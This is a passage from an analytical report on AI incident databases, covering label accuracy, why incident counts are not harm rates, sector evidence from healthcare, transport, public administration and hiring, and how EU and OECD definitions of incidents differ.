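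Zhang and colleagues give results for each field separately. These are for the model with which they coded all 54,386 of their incidents.

| Field | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 80% | 0.53 |
| Intent | 78% | 0.54 |
| Timing | 94% | 0.34 |
| Risk level under European law | 54% | 0.40 |

The *F1 score* for a label combines the share of cases with that label that the model finds and the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct. Accuracy in the timing row can mislead because nearly all reported incidents happen after deployment. A program that always gave that answer would be very accurate but would never find an exception. The model was wrong almost half the time on risk level, which has four possible values.

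Classifying an incident repeatedly helps only with random errors. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. If the model misunderstands "intent", it will usually make the same mistake all three times.

### Overlap, intent and breadth

Better coders would not solve every problem, because many of the categories overlap. A hospital program that works badly for Black patients fits three MIT subdomains: discrimination, unequal performance and lack of capability. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately allow several labels per incident, which avoids an arbitrary choice but makes the totals exceed the number of incidents. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) puts each reported harm into exactly one MIT domain, so its shares add up to 100 per cent but omit any other domains that a harm fits.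 Figures from the two methods therefore can't be compared.

Coders usually have to judge intent from press reports, and journalists seldom know what a company knew. A coder's judgement can depend on whether the article quotes an angry claimant or the company's apology. Robodebt would have looked like a mistake until the Royal Commission reported, so a coder should date each judgement of intent and review it after an inquiry. The description of RiskNet's causal labels lists only two values for intent, intentional and unintentional, which pushes coders to guess.

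Broad categories are easy to apply but give little guidance on what to repair. "Lack of capability or robustness" was the most common subdomain in RiskNet, accounting for about 20 per cent of the labels. That subdomain could cover Ofqual's formula, the swapped formulas in Dutch probation and a sepsis model used on a new kind of patient. Ofqual needed a different target, the probation service needed its code corrected, and the hospital needed new data.

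In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the MIT, AIAAIC and OECD schemes do not connect particular failures with particular remedies. They used a language model to search 9,705 news articles for what organisations did after an incident, and found some response in 6,893. They added four categories to an existing MIT list of remedies, drawn from published frameworks, because it did not cover all of these responses. One of the four is "avoidance and denial", for organisations that reject responsibility and change nothing.

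This is useful evidence of how organisations react, but despite the title it does not show which reactions work. An article written a week after an accident can report that a company withdrew a feature, but not whether the next version was safer. To find out, someone would have to check later whether the same systems had failed in the same way again.

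## What incident records show about each sector

CSET's random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database gives the best general count of faults. Hoffmann sorted the entries by mechanism and linked 89 to AI failure, far more than to any other mechanism. An incident can have several causes, so her counts overlap. For 48 incidents, she could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one.

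Given the sample size, AI failures probably make up between 38 and 51 per cent of all the database's entries. Hoffmann infers that organisations keep deploying AI for tasks it cannot yet do reliably. Many of the entries support this, but the sample contains only systems that someone had reported, so it can't show how common such deployments are.

### The size of the databases

The AI Incident Database held more than 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and its editors had added 279 of them that year. The AIAAIC repository holds more than 2,200 incidents, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. The OECD's monitor sorts news stories by computer, and *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* gives the monitor's total for 2024 alone as 6,926.

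| Collection | Incidents | Who or what selects them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,200 (October 2025) | Contributors and editors |
| AIAAIC | More than 2,200 | Contributors and editors |
| OECD monitor | 6,926 in 2024 | Software |
| RiskNet | 54,386 | Software |

The totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected, and some people quote the number of reports instead of the number of incidents. Zhang and colleagues give about 5,000 reports for the AI Incident Database and more than 4,500 for AIAAIC. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covers 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which had 4,743 reports, or about five each.

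Data on how incidents divide among sectors are incomplete. Healthcare accounted for 360, or about 5 per cent, of the OECD monitor's incidents in 2024. Hoffmann mentions dozens of incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve partly automated cars, and at least 11 wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. These figures don't show whether software is safer in hospitals than in cars.

### Why the counts are not rates

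The number of incidents in a database is roughly

uses of the system × harm per use × chance that someone records the harm

Press-based collections supply only the result. Two invented services show how misleading it can be.

| | Uses a year | People harmed | Share of harms recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | 1,000,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Benefit screening | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |

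Self-driving taxis have four times as many entries in the incident records as automated benefits systems, but do a hundredth of the harm. Taxi crashes are more likely to be recorded because they happen in front of witnesses, whereas a wrongly refused benefit is reported only in a letter to the claimant.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends combining incident counts with data on how widely people use each system and what encourages them to report. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* cites research from other safety-critical fields which found that recorded rates depend partly on whether staff can report confidentially or without punishment. For example, a hospital that stops punishing nurses for reporting errors may appear more dangerous even if they make no more errors than before.

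Some harms never become entries because they don't happen as separate events. Hoffmann's examples include the effect of AI companions on human relationships. A medical model's gradual loss of accuracy poses a similar problem, since each missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Healthcare

Healthcare has the most detailed incident study. For *Uncovering AI's hidden risks*, Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) searched 15 public sources and found 488 records of health-related incidents from 2012 to 2025. Removing duplicates left 295 incidents, so counting every record would have overstated the total by about two-thirds.

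| Main themes | Incidents | Closest accident types |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic and clinical errors | 120 | Functionality failure, distributional shift |
| Bias, discrimination and unequal care | 92 | Wrong target, distributional shift |
| Privacy, data security and surveillance | 77 | Mostly outside the 2016 list |

Most of the incidents come from the United States (243), followed by Britain (57). The country figures add up to more than the total of 295 incidents, so some incidents must be counted under several countries. The American count may be high because the country uses more medical AI, but also because it has many English-language reporters and an active device regulator.

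"Health-related" also covers more than medical decisions. The cases include a chatbot that encouraged an adolescent to kill his parents and a recommendation program that showed children self-harm tutorials. A hospital that wants to know how diagnostic software fails should count these separately. *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May, 2025), an earlier study, found 82 health-related incidents in AIAAIC alone.

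Denecke and colleagues compare their 295 incidents with about 4.4 million reports in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems, and take the gap as a sign of underreporting. Many incidents probably do go unreported, but the comparison can't show how many, because MAUDE covers every kind of medical device and most contain no AI.

American law requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors can report problems but don't have to.

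Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the about three years TruDi was on the market without AI, and at least 100 such reports in the roughly four years after the manufacturer added a machine-learning program in 2021. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, and two of them allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. The reports contain little information about what caused the malfunctions and injuries.

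The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold. If surgeons also used the device nine times as often, the rate of reports per use did not change. Surgeons may also have been more willing to report problems while the software was new. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection, and Reuters could not verify the patients' claims. A coder should record the injuries and list their cause as undetermined.

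*From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, in which 16 per cent described actual harm and 4 per cent described near misses. The small share of near misses suggests underreporting, because near misses far outnumber injuries in most safety-critical work. Staff who catch an error in time may see no reason to report it.

Recalls are easier to turn into a rate because the FDA publishes the number of authorised devices. In one study, manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8 per cent. Another review, described by Reuters, linked 60 devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 per cent came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. However, a recall rate counts only discovered faults, so it depends on whether anyone looks for them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357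 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had studies of outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

Device law also doesn't cover software that doesn't count as a device, such as an insurer's program for predicting how long a patient needs care. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety organisation, notes that no central body in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong results. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers of safety, quality or compliance, 31 per cent had seen a result they thought wrong or misleading in the past year, and 9 per cent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The sample is small, and ECRI was advertising its own reporting service, but it is still worrying that 35 per cent did not know whether they had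 seen an error, since finding errors is their job.

Near misses can enter the record by chance. In an AI Incident Database entry dated February 2026, a nurse in Nevada describes how a sepsis alert triggered an order for intravenous fluids that could have harmed a dialysis patient. She objected, and a doctor changed the treatment. This had happened "a few years" earlier, and it is in the database only because she told a magazine. The editors had no date for the event, so they used the article's, and a graph of incidents by year would put this one in the wrong year.

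Reports from hospital staff are a more promising source. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) examines AI-related events in Pennsylvania's patient-safety database. Such reports can reveal cases that journalists miss, but only if staff realise that AI was involved.

### Transport

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes in which a car's automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers driverless cars and, for more serious crashes, driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, for example by giving companies five days instead of one to file the first report of a severe crash.

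NHTSA's mandatory crash reporting finds many crashes that the press would ignore, but calculating crash rates from its counts also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had very many equipped cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer without such a connection might not learn of a crash unless the driver complained. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies.

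Exposure data are better for driverless cars. California has required companies that test there to report their mileage, and Waymo publishes its own. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that across 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo has an interest in the result, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error. Even so, nobody can make a comparable calculation for benefits software. Driver assistance is harder to assess than driverless cars, because companies don't have to publish how far people drive with it on, and drivers tend to use it on easier roads.

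The accuracy of crash reports also depends on companies' honesty. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging.

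The omission changes how the accident is classified. In the first version, a human driver causes an accident that the taxi could hardly avoid. In the full version, the taxi's software mistook the impact for a side collision and followed its normal procedure of moving out of traffic, while a woman was underneath the car. This is an AI failure, and probably also a missing safety feature, since the car did not check whether it was safe to move.

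Lawyers hired by Cruise found that its staff had played a video of the crash to regulators over a faulty connection, without pointing out that the car had dragged the victim. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The truth came out because there was a video and the victim survived. A company that leaves a software error out of a report about a damaged bumper is much less likely to be caught.

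Crash investigations show what happened inside the car better than press stories or company forms do, and they also cover the driver. Hoffmann cites NHTSA's finding that manufacturers' design choices are partly responsible for *automation complacency*, the combination of too much trust in a system and wandering attention. But investigators examine few crashes, usually fatal or otherwise striking ones, so their reports can't provide a rate either.

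### Public administration

Governments have begun to publish registers of the algorithms they use. Britain and the Netherlands have national registers, and Golpayegani and colleagues list a European Union database for high-risk systems among the AI Act's requirements. A claimant can learn from a register that software may have affected her case. But registers list systems rather than accidents, and they help her only if the agency has entered the relevant system. An agency that considers wage averaging to be arithmetic might never register it.

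The best evidence on accidents comes from people with the legal power to see the files. Inspectors found the swapped formulas in Dutch probation software by comparing it with the published version, a royal commission obtained the Robodebt officials' warnings, and a lawsuit exposed the coding errors in Arkansas. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which classifies 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024, acknowledges that cases known only inside companies and government bodies are missing or underrepresented because these organisations rarely disclose them.

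Harm in public administration often surfaces late, partly because each claimant sees only her own decision. Suppose a coding error harms ten people a month, 2 per cent of them complain, and one complaint in ten leads someone to inspect the software. The office can then expect one such inspection every

1 ÷ (10 × 0.02 × 0.1) = 50 months

A larger error should surface sooner, but the agency may resist correcting it. Robodebt still lasted more than four years. The tribunal repeatedly rejected its debts but did not publish decisions at that level, so one claimant's victory did little to help the next. The Dutch probation error lasted about eight years, and the people assessed would have found it especially hard to notice because it usually made them look less dangerous.

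Court records are biased too. Courts hear cases from people who can find a lawyer, and they may decide a narrower question than whether the software was right, as in Arkansas. A settlement may end a case before anyone establishes what officials knew. Audits avoid some of these problems because auditors can choose what to examine, but they examine few systems, usually after somebody has complained.

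### Employment, credit and housing

Rejected job applicants usually don't learn whether a person or a program rejected them, and they can't see who else was rejected. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, began with a lucky test by an applicant, who submitted two applications that differed only in the date of birth. The company offered an interview for the application with the later date. The commission alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified people. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, someone set the software to reject these applicants, so this was not an accident.

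Accidental discrimination is harder to prove. Derek Mobley says that employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's software. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants over 40 join his age-discrimination claim. Workday denies the claim. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. That is one of the few denominators available in this sector, but it doesn't show how many of the rejections a program recommended.

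In housing, tenants with rent vouchers sued SafeRent, whose scores help landlords choose applicants. They alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, which pays much of the rent. If so, credit history was a bad proxy for whether the landlord would get paid. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Credit decisions are somewhat easier to examine because American lenders must give reasons for a refusal and regulators can inspect their records. These inspections can also clear a company. In 2019, customers complained publicly that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined nearly 400,000 applications and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. A database that relied on the first week's news would list a case of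 bias that the best available evidence does not support.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether their software plays a large enough role to need an audit, so those without a published audit could be either complying with the law or evading it. Federal cases may also become rarer. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to *disparate impact*, the legal theory that covers rules that unintentionally harm one group. Most accidental discrimination falls under that theory.

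### What the law counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

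The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but ten days if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident it identifies.

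None of this produces much data yet. According to a July 2026 account in The National Law Review, amendments that took effect that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The reporting rule applies to high-risk systems, so companies have little reason to file reports before those dates.

The OECD's definition covers similar harms but doesn't require them to be serious, and it counts anything that could plausibly lead to an incident as a hazard. It is meant for collecting and comparing events, so it doesn't require anyone to report them. The two definitions also treat some of the same events quite differently.

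| Event | EU serious incident | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse stops a dangerous treatment that software suggested | No, because no harm followed | Hazard |
| A benefits model stops a correct payment | Perhaps, if it breaches rights obligations | Incident, if the household suffers a loss |
| A fixed rule creates false debts | Probably not, because it isn't AI | Doubtful for the same reason |
| A driverless taxi drags a pedestrian | No, because EU vehicle law applies instead | Incident |
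| A medical model slowly becomes less accurate | Only if someone connects it with a serious harm | Hazard until harm follows |
| An accurate shift planner makes wages unpredictable | Probably not | Perhaps, as a breach of labour rights |

The EU definition would therefore exclude most near misses and small repeated harms, and so the early signs of many larger accidents. The AI Act also makes an exception for medical devices, whose makers report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act because device law already covers injuries. Anyone who wants a full record of medical accidents will have to combine the reports made under both laws.

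The OECD definition would cover more cases, but only if someone applies it correctly. In the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* (2026), the monitor's software labels a study of chatbots as an incident because the chatbots' advice has "led or could lead" to harm. The OECD defines an event that could lead to harm, but has not, as a hazard. Unless the study identified someone who was harmed by following the advice, the monitor has counted a research result as an incident.

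### The evidence by sector

In the table below, evidence is *strong* if an official investigation, a court or researchers with access to the system's records established the mechanism. It is *moderate* if it comes from experiments, settlements or reports that leave the cause partly open, and *weak* if it consists of allegations or isolated cases. The grades describe only the available evidence, so there may still be a great deal of harm where the grade is *weak*.

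| Mechanism | Healthcare | Transport | Public administration | Employment, credit and housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target or side effect | Strong: cost as a proxy for illness | Weak | Strong: averaged income | Moderate: tenant scores, shift planning |
| Software that fails at its task | Moderate: device reports and recalls | Strong: the Uber and Cruise crashes | Strong: care hours, probation scores | Weak: mostly unproven claims |
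| Distributional shift | Strong for lost accuracy, weak for injuries | Weak: investigators rarely see training data | Weak: Idaho's outdated cost data | None found |
| Testing on the public | Weak | Strong: the Uber crash | Moderate: voice recognition used without a pilot | None found |
| Failed human review | Moderate: experiments with clinicians | Strong: inattentive drivers | Moderate: reviewers whose error rate nobody measured | Weak: applicants can't see who checked |
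| Organisations and rules | Moderate: opioid scores | Strong: Uber's safety culture | Strong: Dutch childcare debts | Weak |
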